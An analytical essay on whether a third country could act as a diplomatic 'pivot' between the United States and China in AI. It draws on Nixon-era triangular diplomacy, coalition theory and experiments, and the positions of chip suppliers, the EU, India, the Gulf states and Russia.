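In 2025 some American officials hoped to undo this by drawing Russia away from China, a plan that commentators called a "reverse Kissinger". Donald Trump had said before returning to office that he would have to "un-unite" the two powers. In February 2025 his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, warned against letting Russia become China's permanent "junior partner".

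The plan assumes that China is now more dangerous than Russia, so the United States should lean towards Russia as the weaker power. Kissinger told Nixon in 1972 that he expected this moment to come. The premise is sound on relative power, since China's economy is nearly nine times the size of Russia's, according to Stuart Reid in *The China-Russia Axis*. But Russia is fighting a war in Europe, and the allies Washington would want on its side against China are the ones most afraid of Russia. Nixon's trip shocked Japan and Taiwan, and a deal with Moscow at Ukraine's expense could do the United States much more harm.

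It also assumes that there is a quarrel to exploit. Reid gives evidence that there might be one: China is edging Russia out of Central Asia, Chinese spies try to steal Russian military secrets, and Russia's security services privately call the Chinese "the enemy". Sceptics consider the partnership more fragile than it looks, according to a report from the Council on Foreign Relations. The Asan Forum's *Country Report* (2025), a survey of Chinese publications, found writers who dismissed Russian "dependency" as a Western invention but suggested that Russia's further turn towards China might not last more than a decade.

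Reid still thinks the plan is unrealistic, because friction of this kind is common among allies and the two countries have no split like that of the 1970s. *Can Kissinger's Cold War Diplomacy Guide Today's Russia–China Challenge?* and Brookings' *America's lost advantage in the strategic triangle* reach the same conclusion. This is the strongest objection, because Chinese and Soviet soldiers had already fought for two weeks in March 1969 before Nixon had done much more than ask for ideas. Today the border is quiet, and the two governments do not argue over Marxist doctrine.

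A third assumption is that American policy can change Russia's choice. Critics of American policy give this some support, because if American pressure brought Russia and China together, easing it might loosen their partnership. Lyle Goldstein sees the United States as the main force behind the partnership, through NATO expansion, the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the US military presence around China. *The Shifting Global Geo-Political Landscape* (Ali, Mu and Yaqub, 2025) describes a "dual-containment paradox", in which Washington pushes the two powers together by trying to contain both at once. Russia Matters' *The China-Russia Relationship and Threats to Vital US Interests* (2024) likewise predicts that the partnership will last as long as each country sees the United States as its principal adversary.

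Reid sees deeper causes, including a shared determination to preserve authoritarian rule and a shared confidence that America is in decline. Events since 2025 support him so far. Trump's courtship of Vladimir Putin had no visible effect on the partnership, and in May 2026 Xi Jinping received Putin in Beijing for roughly their forty-fifth meeting. Goldstein could fairly reply that Western sanctions on Russia remained, so nobody has seen what Moscow would do without them. But even if they were lifted, Putin would have to consider whether the next American president would keep Trump's promises, and that China will still be Russia's neighbour.

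Even if all three assumptions held, the plan would not return the United States to the pivot position it gained under Nixon. If Russia accepted American friendship and kept its friendship with China, Russia would become the pivot, and the United States would only move up from outcast to wing. That would be an improvement for Washington, but Moscow would have the best role and no reason to break with Beijing. Nixon did not face this obstacle in 1971, because China had no friendship with Moscow to give up.

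Lyle Goldstein prefers what he calls a "double Kissinger", in which the United States gradually improves relations with China and Russia at the same time. This is closer to what Nixon and Kissinger did. It would not make the United States a pivot either, unless they fell out with each other, but it would end US isolation and doesn't depend on anyone changing sides.

### The three leaders in Shenzhen, November 2026

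On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of American, Chinese and Russian leaders. On the surface this was the "double Kissinger" in a single afternoon. They issued a "peace declaration" with four points, whose full text appears in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026):

- The three countries committed themselves to reforming the United Nations.
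- They plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products.
- They agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction, and that the immunity of state officials is of paramount importance.
- They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

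The declaration's omissions are more revealing. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no date for the nuclear dialogue and did not mention the three-way arms reduction treaty that Trump has wanted since his first term. China rejects such a treaty because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. The declaration also did not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Putin said that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

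Trump was more enthusiastic. The next day he called the relationship among the three "fantastic" and the declaration the first of its kind, according to Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026). But Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the declaration's best-known sentence in 1985, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including these three, repeated it in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

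The meeting was not the "Yalta 2.0" that many people had feared, a repeat of the 1945 conference at which American, British and Soviet leaders prepared the way for a divided Europe. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote with some relief in its *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin's First Trilateral* that Ukraine and Taiwan were not "on the menu". Daniel Fried, a former American diplomat, agreed that the meeting did not amount to much, but in *A tale of two meetings* (Fried, 2026) he complained of an American president courting authoritarian adversaries.

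Each leader gained from the picture of the three together, according to *Shenzhen summit shows the power the US, China and Russia wield* (Wählisch and Wolff, 2026). Xi showed that he could bring the great powers to China, and Trump had just suffered a defeat in the midterm elections. Putin sat with the other two as an equal after years of Western efforts to isolate him. Jonathan Eyal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Reuters that the passage on international courts was the most interesting part of the text. It also contains the most concrete common interest, since the International Criminal Court has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest.

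The Shenzhen trilateral does not appear to have been a ménage à trois. Hindustan Times' *What the Shenzhen trilateral signalled, and what it didn't* (2026) described the symbolism of a "G3" whose members' wider ambitions still diverge, and the three relationships support that reading. China and Russia are friendly. The United States and Russia are on speaking terms, but sanctions still bar most Russian businesses from trading with the West. ABC News' *Trump China trip* (2026) notes that American officials have also accused both Russia and China of giving Iran satellite imagery and other intelligence during its war with the United States, which both deny.

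Relations between the United States and China are harder to classify. Trump and Xi have a trade truce, and they agreed in Shenzhen that some guardrails on AI would be good. But Xi also warned Trump of "great turbulence" if the United States did not do the right thing over Taiwan. Shenzhen produced only one of the changes that scholars of the Taiwan triangle look for, a promise of more contact. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would stay in touch at working level.

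The summit was therefore mostly display, and the United States still acted as though it was worried about China. On the same trip, Trump met the other members of the Quad (Australia, India and Japan), and they agreed to secure their supplies of critical minerals. Froman thought this meeting arguably mattered more than the summit.

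## What a state needs to act as a pivot

The United States was no weaker in 1979 than in 1972, but it was no longer the pivot between the Soviet Union and China, so a pivot needs more than strength. The other two states, called the wings, must stay hostile to each other, and the pivot must have better relations with each of them than they have with each other. It must be free to side with either and strong enough that both care which it chooses. The wings must also have no easy way to punish the pivot and no way to settle their quarrel without it.

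### Hostile wings and a free hand

The wings have to expect their quarrel to last, because a state that hopes to make peace soon has little reason to make concessions for a third state's friendship. Poland relied on such a quarrel when it signed non-aggression pacts with the Soviet Union in 1932 and Germany in 1934, and its foreign minister, Józef Beck, tried to keep an equal distance from both. Although the enmity between Nazis and Communists had looked like one of the most permanent in Europe, the two governments signed a pact on 23 August 1939 with a secret protocol that divided Poland between them, and by 17 September both had invaded. Poland could not prevent the deal because they could take whatever they needed from it by force.

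Germany lost the pivot role in a different way in the late nineteenth century. Russia and Austria-Hungary were rivals in the Balkans, and the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, stayed on good terms with both. Even after he allied with Austria-Hungary in 1879, he made further agreements with Russia. His successors let the last of these lapse in 1890, and by 1894 Russia had an alliance with France. The German army was as strong as before and the Balkan rivalry continued, but Germany had lost its tie to Russia, one of the two wings.

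Italy had more freedom to choose in 1914 than its treaties suggested. It had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it stayed out of the war that August, arguing that the alliance covered only defence. For nine months both sides bid for its support. Austria-Hungary reluctantly offered some of its own territory. Britain, France and Russia could offer more because the land they were giving away was also Austria-Hungary's, and Italy joined them in the spring of 1915. At the peace conference in 1919 its new allies withheld part of what they had promised, and by then Italy had nobody else to turn to. Taiwan has never had this kind of choice, because China, one of the two powers it would need to play off against each other, claims the island as its territory.

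Ukraine's position in 2013 was closer to Italy's, except that one of the two sides seeking its support could easily hurt it. President Viktor Yanukovych was preparing to sign a trade and political agreement with the European Union while also looking to Russia for money. In August, Russian customs officers held up Ukrainian goods at the border. Yanukovych suspended the European agreement in November, and in December Russia promised $15 billion in loans and cheaper gas. For a few weeks he seemed to have played the two sides successfully. But protesters who had wanted the agreement drove him from office in February 2014, and Russia then seized Crimea. Disrupting trade would hurt Ukraine far more than Russia, so Russia could use threats as well as offers. Yanukovych's own citizens also limited how far he could move toward Russia.

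### How much weight is enough

In *Soziologie* (1908), the German sociologist Georg Simmel called someone who benefits from a quarrel between two others *tertius gaudens*, the third who rejoices. Sometimes the third party does nothing and gains only because the other two are busy with each other. It resembles a pivot only in the other cases, when both rivals want its help and it can support whichever one offers more.

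A three-person duel devised by the economist Martin Shubik is an example of the first kind. In the version Cole (1970) describes in *Uelative Conflict*, A has an 80 per cent chance of eliminating its target, B 70 per cent and C 60 per cent. Each attacks the more dangerous of the other two. Averaged over the six possible orders of attack, A survives 26 per cent of the time, B 49 per cent and C 82 per cent. C does best because A and B attack each other first. But neither seeks C's support, and C has no influence over what they do.

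Simmel also saw that a third party can bargain with its support without being strong, as long as it can give one side an advantage over the other. When the two sides are nearly equal, very little extra strength is enough, which is why small parties can be so influential in a divided parliament.

In 1956 another sociologist, Theodore Caplow, made this more precise in a theory of three-member coalitions. He assumed that stronger members try to control weaker ones, that everyone would rather control two others than one, and that members who combine add their strengths. Suppose A has 45 per cent of the power, B has 35 and C has 20. Any two outweigh the third, since even B and C together have 55. C can make either A or B the winner, and its support is worth as much as A's.

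If A instead has 60 per cent, B has 30 and C has 10, A wins alone. B and C together have only 40, so C's support would not help either A or B win. Counting how often each member takes a coalition past half, across the six orders in which the three could join it, confirms both results. With 45, 35 and 20, each member is decisive in two orders, while with 60, 30 and 10, A is decisive in all six.

The third state matters when its share is larger than the gap between the other two. That gap is 10 points in the first example and 30 in the second. A state with only 10 per cent would still matter if the others had 47 and 43. It could also lose its importance without becoming weaker if one rival pulled far enough ahead of the other.

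Caplow also predicted which coalitions would form, and *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates his theory mathematically and quotes his reasoning. If A, B and C hold shares like 45, 35 and 20, B has no reason to join A, because A would dominate the partnership and B is already stronger than C. B would much rather join C, because B would then be the senior partner and together they would outweigh A. A and C would each accept either partner. Caplow therefore expected C to ally with A or B, but did not expect A and B to ally with each other.

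With shares like 60, 30 and 10, he expected no coalition unless C found some "extraneous means" of persuading A. For a state, those means could be a scarce mineral.

### Coalition experiments

Psychologists have tested Caplow's idea since the 1950s, often with small samples and imaginary prizes. In *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (2021), Wissink, van Beest and colleagues repeated the test with more people and real payments. In their game, A owned four acres, B owned three and C owned two. A developer would pay €100,000 for at least five acres, so any two owners could make the sale. Those two had to agree how to split the money, and the third got nothing. Each player received a small cash bonus in proportion to what they won.

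| Coalition | Acres | Students (52 groups) | Online players (80 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| A and C | 6 | 15 | 22 |
| B and C | 5 | 35 | 52 |

The strongest player joined only 17 of the 52 student coalitions, while the weakest joined 50. On average across all the student groups, A earned about €18,000 in game money, B €40,000 and C €42,000.

C was popular partly because it asked for less. Strictly speaking, the owners were equally powerful, because each needed exactly one of the others, yet C usually took less than half, averaging €43,000 in its coalitions with B. Wissink and colleagues attribute this to a belief that people should receive a share in proportion to what they put in. A's first offers asked for about €60,000 on average and C's for €42,000, but players avoided A even before they had seen what it would ask. A joined 9 of 15 coalitions when its first offer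 was more generous than B's, and 8 of 37 otherwise. A small state that behaved like C would seldom lack a partner, but it would get less than a pivot could demand.

Cole also found that how partners divide the prize affects whom they choose. When they had to split it in proportion to strength, the two weaker players allied in almost every game. When they had to split it equally, the two stronger players often allied as well. Practice may also affect the choice of partner. In 1960 Harold Kelley and John Arrowood had the same groups play a similar game between 10 and 70 times, and the players' choices changed considerably. Governments deal with each other for decades, so they may behave more like practised players than first-time ones.

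A second difference from the land game is that nobody can force a state to honour an alliance. Cole's players tended to fight on without an agreement when they had to trust their partners to keep it. A weak state has an added reason for caution because, if C helps B to destroy A, C is left alone with B, which has almost twice C's power. C would be safer keeping both rivals in the game and committing to neither, as a pivot does.

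### When a stronger friend is worth more

Under the power-weighted score, A and B both do better by allying with each other than with C, yet Caplow ruled out that alliance and only 2 of the 52 student groups formed it. If A, B and C have shares of 45, 35 and 20, and the excluded state is hostile to both allies, B scores 57.5 by allying with A and 7.5 by allying with C. A scores 42.5 with B and 12.5 with C.

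The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what a partner contributes. In the land game the prize was fixed, so any acres beyond the fifth were useless and a bigger partner would only take a larger share. If the developer had paid €20,000 an acre instead, A and B could have sold their land for €140,000, while B and C would still have received only €100,000. With the money split equally, B would have earned €70,000 with A and €50,000 with C.

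Caplow's theory fits contests won by the side with more than half the total strength, such as a vote or a war to the finish. The weighted score fits trade, investment and access to technology better, because a larger friend has more to offer even if nobody wins. Many rivalries involve both, so a small state may be useful to a great power in a possible war but matter very little to its economy.

AI rivalry could also be a mixture. If compute alone decided a race between the United States and China, no third power could tip it at present, because by Segal's figures their shares differ by about 60 percentage points and everyone else combined has only 10 percent. But a country that buys chips or models may want the supplier with the most to sell.

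### Hedgers, partners and reluctant pivots

In *Pivot, Hedger, or Partner*, Wu (2017) compares Taiwan with Ukraine and argues that small and medium-sized states caught between two great powers can act as a pivot, a hedger or a partner. A partner commits to one side. It gains protection but can no longer threaten to leave, at least while the commitment holds.

A hedger keeps ties with both powers to limit its own risk. *Light or Heavy Hedging* (2020) describes two opposing sets of policies. One set pleases a great power to gain from trade and diplomacy, and the other protects the hedger if relations with that power worsen, even though this may annoy it. For example, a government might welcome a great power's investment while buying weapons from that power's rival.

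Scholars disagree about what "hedging" means. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) cite one study that treats it as little more than prudent diplomacy, and another that traces it to disagreements between a government's departments. In *The Hedgers*, Laïdi and Tiberghien (2026) apply the word to states of the Global South navigating between the United States and China, particularly those with large resources and ambitions.

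A hedger and a pivot can look the same, since both kinds of state visit both great powers' capitals and sign agreements in each. Penn Asian Review's *Taipei, Beijing, and Washington* (2011) reports on a talk in which Wu himself asked whether Taiwan, when it improved relations with Beijing after 2008, was hedging, playing the pivot or bandwagoning (joining the stronger side). A better way to tell a hedger from a pivot is to ask how much the great powers would lose if the state changed sides. If they would lose little, the state is a hedger, however busy its diplomacy.

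Like a pivot, a neutral state deals with both rivals, but it promises to stay out of their fight. Switzerland benefited from this promise in the Cold War because both sides believed it. A pivot benefits because each side thinks it might change its alignment, so acting as a neutral would weaken a state's position as a pivot, and vice versa.

Some states become pivots without wanting to. Wu (2005), in *From Romantic Triangle to Marriage?*, argued that such an "unwilling pivot" may find the strain of standing between two rivals too great. It then tends to lean towards the weaker one, especially if the stronger is becoming a threat. Wu's precedent was Germany, which at first treated Russia and Austria-Hungary impartially but became bound to Austria-Hungary as the quarrel over the Balkans worsened. He saw the United States moving towards Taiwan in the same way.

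Ho and Liu studied the same years and concluded the opposite, that Washington tended to side with China because China was stronger. Wu's view has held up better, because the United States came to treat China as its main rival and moved closer to Taiwan, though without a formal alliance. A pivot may side with either wing. The stronger wing is a more valuable friend while the pivot feels safe from it, but once it becomes threatening, the pivot has reason to support the weaker one.

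Wu attributes the cause mainly to the structure of the triangle rather than to the leaders involved. The German case only partly supports this, because Bismarck's government still had a treaty with Russia eleven years after allying with Austria-Hungary, and different leaders decided not to renew it.

### Using the position to prevent a war

A state may want good relations with two rivals mainly to stop them from fighting. Crawford's *Pivotal Deterrence* (2003) studies four attempts to do this. Bismarck kept Russia and Austria-Hungary from war in the 1870s, while Britain failed to keep France and Germany from war in 1914. In the 1960s the United States tried to restrain Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, and India and Pakistan over Kashmir.

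Pivotal deterrence relies on threats, as Knopf (2006) explains in his review of the book *Pivotal Deterrence*. If one rival needs the pivot's help to win, the pivot can threaten to stay neutral. If that rival would attack even if the pivot stayed neutral, the pivot has to threaten to help the other side. For example, in June 1964 President Lyndon Johnson warned Turkey that if it invaded Cyprus, its NATO allies might not defend it against the Soviet Union, and Turkey held back.

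The pivot must restrain one rival without encouraging the other, so Crawford recommends keeping both unsure of what it will do. This can backfire because each rival may try to provoke the other into escalating first, hoping the pivot will blame the one that escalated.

Crawford argues that a pivot can succeed only if the rivals have no other useful ally, a condition that a model with only three players leaves out. In 1914 France had Russia and Germany had Austria-Hungary, so neither depended on Britain alone. In the 1960s Pakistan could turn to China and India to the Soviet Union. Knopf objects that this theory gives leaders little help in a crisis, because they cannot quickly change which allies are available to others. The theory is still a useful test of whether a state is in a position to act as a pivot.

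Summaries of Crawford's book differ on how strong such a state must be. A review, also called *Pivotal Deterrence* (2004), lists among his conditions that the pivot be at least as powerful as the two adversaries. In Knopf's summary, it need only be able to affect the outcome of a war between them. Knopf's version is closer to Caplow's arithmetic, in which a state with 20 per cent of the power can decide a contest between states with 45 and 35. Equal strength would make the pivot's threats more believable, but Italy attracted offers from both sides in 1915 without it.

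### Suppliers and brokers

A state that controls a chokepoint can matter to both rivals even if its army does not, but to act as a pivot it must also be free to decide who gets the goods. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) reports that South Korea was expected to make more than 60 per cent of the world's memory chips in 2025, and that more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. But its two main chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, use American equipment in their Chinese factories. After Washington restricted exports of that equipment in 2022, the companies needed waivers to keep supplying those factories, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers.

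Tran argues that South Korea's delays and mixed signals still gave it bargaining power, because American pressure might push it towards China. The waivers did give its companies more time, but they also gave Washington an easy way to punish those companies, so South Korea looks more like a hedger with valuable goods than a pivot.

A broker helps two rivals deal with each other, as Pakistan did when it carried messages between Washington and Beijing before Kissinger's trip in 1971. A broker succeeds by bringing the rivals closer together, whereas a pivot can lose its advantage if the other two states become friends.

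Tran sees an opening for brokers in AI governance. Even someone with full access to a large model may be unable to explain why it produced a particular answer, so governments have to rely on audits, certificates and records of how the developer tested it. Rivals who do not trust each other's checks might accept those of a third country, or have that country translate between their rules.

Singapore works with the United States, China and the European Union on separate tasks without joining any of them in a broader bloc. It published a framework for governing AI in 2019 and has kept revising it. Its rules connect international principles and technical standards with those of its Southeast Asian neighbours. India has concentrated more on the aims of AI policy. When it hosted the G20 summit of major economies in 2023, it used its control of the agenda to shift discussion from security and precaution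 to development and inclusion.

These examples are better evidence of influence over rules and wording than of power over the rivalry itself. Neither shows Washington and Beijing bidding against each other for the broker's support. Tran likewise does not claim that a central position leads directly to leverage. If the United States and China agreed to limit some AI systems, a trusted auditor could become very useful, since each would want proof that the other was complying. But the auditor would have to be impartial to be trusted, and it would lose that trust if it offered to take a side in return for better terms.

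## Which state or group could be a third AI power

People use "third AI power" to describe at least three roles. A builder trains its own frontier models, a supplier controls something that both the United States and China need to make AI, and a courted state has a market, money or votes that both want. A country can be strong in one role and weak in the others. Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips but has no frontier model, and India has an enormous number of potential users but no leading-edge chip factory.

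A pivot needs something that both leaders would be worse off without, and the freedom to give it to either of them. It does not have to build AI itself. Italy was a pivot in 1915 even though it was much weaker than several of the powers competing for its support.

### The distance to the two leaders

No country other than the United States and China builds models at the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets the frontier threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, a figure taken from a Californian law. The two borderline cases, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, were below it on 30 July 2026.

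Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that about 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, counting the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share a little higher, at about an eighth, counting smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies use remotely.

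On these figures, as on Segal's older ones, the rest of the world combined could not decide a race that depended on compute alone. Those countries hold 18 per cent between them, so even as a single bloc they would begin to matter only if the American share fell below 50 per cent and China's rose above 32.

Other countries look closer to the two leaders when measured by the number of models they produce. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites figures from South Korea's science ministry showing that the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. South Korea's total is striking for a country with far fewer resources, but its models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

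Money explains much of this. Brookings cites figures of nearly $286 billion for American private investment in AI in 2025 and only $12.4 billion for reported Chinese private investment, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money that the state directs. Brookings expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. In July the European Union opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres. It is offering up to €10 billion of public money and hopes investors will add at least €20 billion. The first centre will probably not open until the middle of 2028. A discovery that made training much cheaper would help Europe, but the leaders could use it too.

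### The chip suppliers

Suppliers have a much better claim to being a third AI power. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, describes near-monopolies at every layer of AI production, and several of the most important are outside the two leading countries.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML and its partners needed about two decades to develop them, so neither the United States nor China could replace them quickly, although China is trying. But ASML makes a key part, the light source, in California, and American export rules cover some chip equipment made abroad with American technology. The Dutch government has kept these machines from China since 2019. Allowing their sale there would risk ASML's supply of parts and the Dutch alliance with the United States.

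One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but moving most of its production would take many years. For RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, American officials and people from industry played through a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan and found that there were generally no good short-term ways to cope with the disruption to chip supplies.

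The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* calls the United States, China and Taiwan a strategic triangle, but Taiwan cannot play the other two off against each other. It cannot offer to change sides, because China claims the island and the United States arms it. Both countries need Taiwan's chips, which gives them a reason to avoid a war that could destroy the factories. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply.

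South Korea is the most interesting supplier because its companies make most of the very fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts, and China is very short of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be about 1 per cent if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. In principle, the South Korean government's decisions on memory exports could therefore make a real difference to Chinese AI.

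In practice South Korea has little room to make that decision. It relies on American troops for its defence and on American equipment in its factories. Its advantage also would not last forever, since America's Micron makes similar memory and Chinese firms are developing their own. South Korea can delay and bargain, but supplying Huawei freely would jeopardise its relations with its largest ally and its best customers.

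Japan makes many of the wafers, chemicals and machines that chip factories need, but using this position as leverage gives its customers a reason to find other sources. In 2019, during a quarrel with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan tried using it by tightening controls on exports of three chip-making materials. Korean factories kept running, and within about two years Korean companies had found other sources for much of one of the materials, hydrogen fluoride.

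Japan also depends on the United States for AI processors. Brookings describes Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing AI models for robots and factories. Its computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves the project exposed to American export rules.

All four suppliers therefore rely on the United States for their security, and they sell goods that depend in some way on American technology or customers. They can bargain with Washington over the terms of their help, but they could not plausibly offer the same help to Beijing.

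### The European Union, India and the Gulf states

The European Union's main asset is its market. Its public authorities alone buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, and neither leader could easily find another customer that large. The EU also regulates AI, and of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, it is the only one that legally requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them.

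Researchers disagree about how far the EU's AI rules reach beyond Europe. When European privacy law took effect, many companies rebuilt their data systems to comply, then found it cheapest to use the same systems everywhere. AI may be different, because a developer can sell one model worldwide and write the extra documents only for European customers. Schwab and colleagues also report the opposite argument, that the EU's code of practice asks for safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to change for each market. Even if so, rules that bind American and Chinese companies equally favour neither side, so they give the EU influence over the technology but not over the rivalry between the US and China.

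To act as a pivot, the EU would have to offer to open its market to one leader and close it to the other. That offer would not be very believable. European governments and companies already run on American cloud services, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) expects this dependence to continue. Most EU members also count on the United States for protection against Russia, which China supports. They also have trouble making decisions quickly. France, for example, at first opposed joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative that the EU entered in June 2026.

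India has more freedom to choose its partners. It has no alliance with the United States, buys arms from Russia and has guarded its independence since the Cold War. It hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in 2026, and it has a vast number of users and engineers who are hard to replace. But India would find it hard to withhold them, because shutting out American AI services would hurt Indian users well before it hurt the American companies.

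India's relations with China are a further obstacle. After a deadly border clash in 2020, India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps, so Chinese companies have much less to lose there than American ones. India could use this to get better terms from Washington, particularly by running Chinese open-weight models when American ones are too expensive or restricted. This would be hedging, and India would become a pivot only if Beijing also started competing for its support.

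The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can offer money, energy and space for data centres. A large data centre for Stargate, the OpenAI-led computing programme, is under construction in Abu Dhabi. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* suggests that European countries could also use Gulf partnerships to expand their computing capacity and spread it among more providers.

Money and land are the easiest of these assets to replace. American technology companies can pay for most of their own expansion, and they can build elsewhere if the Gulf becomes dangerous. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Gulf data centres also need American chips, which require American licences. The UAE has already faced a choice between the two powers. Its leading AI company, G42, sold its Chinese holdings and removed Chinese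 equipment before receiving a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024.

Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, looks at India and the UAE and concludes that complete control over AI is unrealistic for most countries, but that they do not have to depend on the United States or China. This seems right, and a country in that position is a successful hedger. Washington has some reason to treat such countries well. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the United States' lead gives it only a narrow, and probably shrinking, chance to shape how AI spreads.

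### Russia and the evidence from research ties

Russia could be the third power at a summit without being a third AI power. It has nuclear weapons, oil, gas and a veto in the UN Security Council, but almost nothing that the United States or China needs for AI. Western chipmakers stopped selling to it after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and it now relies heavily on China for electronics. If it moved towards the United States, China would lose a valuable partner, but not a supplier of AI models or chips, or a large market.

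Scientific papers give some evidence of where Russia and the other candidates have been heading. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) collected almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. For each year, they counted how many papers researchers from each pair of countries wrote together and how often they cited each other.

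Counts of joint papers can mislead, because countries that publish a lot have many joint papers with everyone. In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But those 52 made up almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 made up about 5 per cent of Italy's.

Gallo and colleagues therefore compared the real counts with chance. For each year they generated 500 random networks, in which every country kept roughly its real number of partner countries and its real total of joint papers or citations. They then measured how far each real count was from the random average:

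z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

A tie counted as significant if its z averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021. The United States had significant joint research ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had no significant tie with each other. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, but still fewer than chance would predict given how much both countries publish. The shortfall has grown since 2000.

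Next, Gallo and colleagues followed the scores for joint papers and citations from 2000 to 2021. They called two countries converging if both scores rose, and diverging if both fell. For the 30 countries that publish the most AI research, the main results were:

| Direction of research ties | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Towards both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
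| Towards China, no clear trend with the United States | Russia, Brazil, Spain, Australia and others |
| Towards China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

Russia's placement fits its partnership with China, and in a second version of the test Russia also moved away from the United States. In that version, Australia changed groups and moved closer to both the United States and China. The other placements changed fairly little.

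France, Japan and the others in the second row look a little like pivots, since they have grown closer to both leaders while the leaders have drifted apart. But there are six of them, so neither leader needs any particular one. They are better placed to act as brokers, which is roughly what Gallo and colleagues hope for when they call these countries bridges.

The last row suggests that research ties are weak evidence of political alignment. Taiwan and South Korea moved towards China in research while they depended on the United States for their defence, and India did too, even though Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash in 2020. Researchers look for good partners, often nearby, and China had a growing number of them. The data also cover papers only up to 2021, the year before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so the ties may look different now.

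### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of a candidate's assets also depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describe four scenarios. These differ in the speed of progress at the frontier and in the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

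They describe Chokepoint World as fast progress combined with a large gap, and the names of the other three fit the remaining combinations. The last column of the table below shows how the conditions for a pivot apply to each of the four.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Could a pivot exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Almost certainly not |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Yes, if China's best systems are close to America's |
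| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Perhaps briefly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Yes, but for small stakes |

In Chokepoint World, more compute keeps producing dramatic gains. The leading laboratories protect their methods and stop others from training cheap models on their best models' outputs. American export controls keep China short of chips, so the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly. The US government also restricts who may use the best American systems. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* similarly argues that when AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow with time.

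A pivot needs two rivals that are close enough for its choice to matter, so it could not exist for long in this scenario. Suppliers would still be important. Winter-Levy and his colleagues argue that chokepoints are valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. But a supplier such as the Netherlands or South Korea would use its chokepoint to persuade Washington not to cut it off. Beijing would have little to offer instead, so the supplier could have leverage over Washington without being able to choose between the two rivals.

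Military competition could narrow the choice further. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a great power that expects AI to decide wars will guard its best systems closely and limit what third countries can learn about them. It would probably also trust a country less if that country dealt with its rival.

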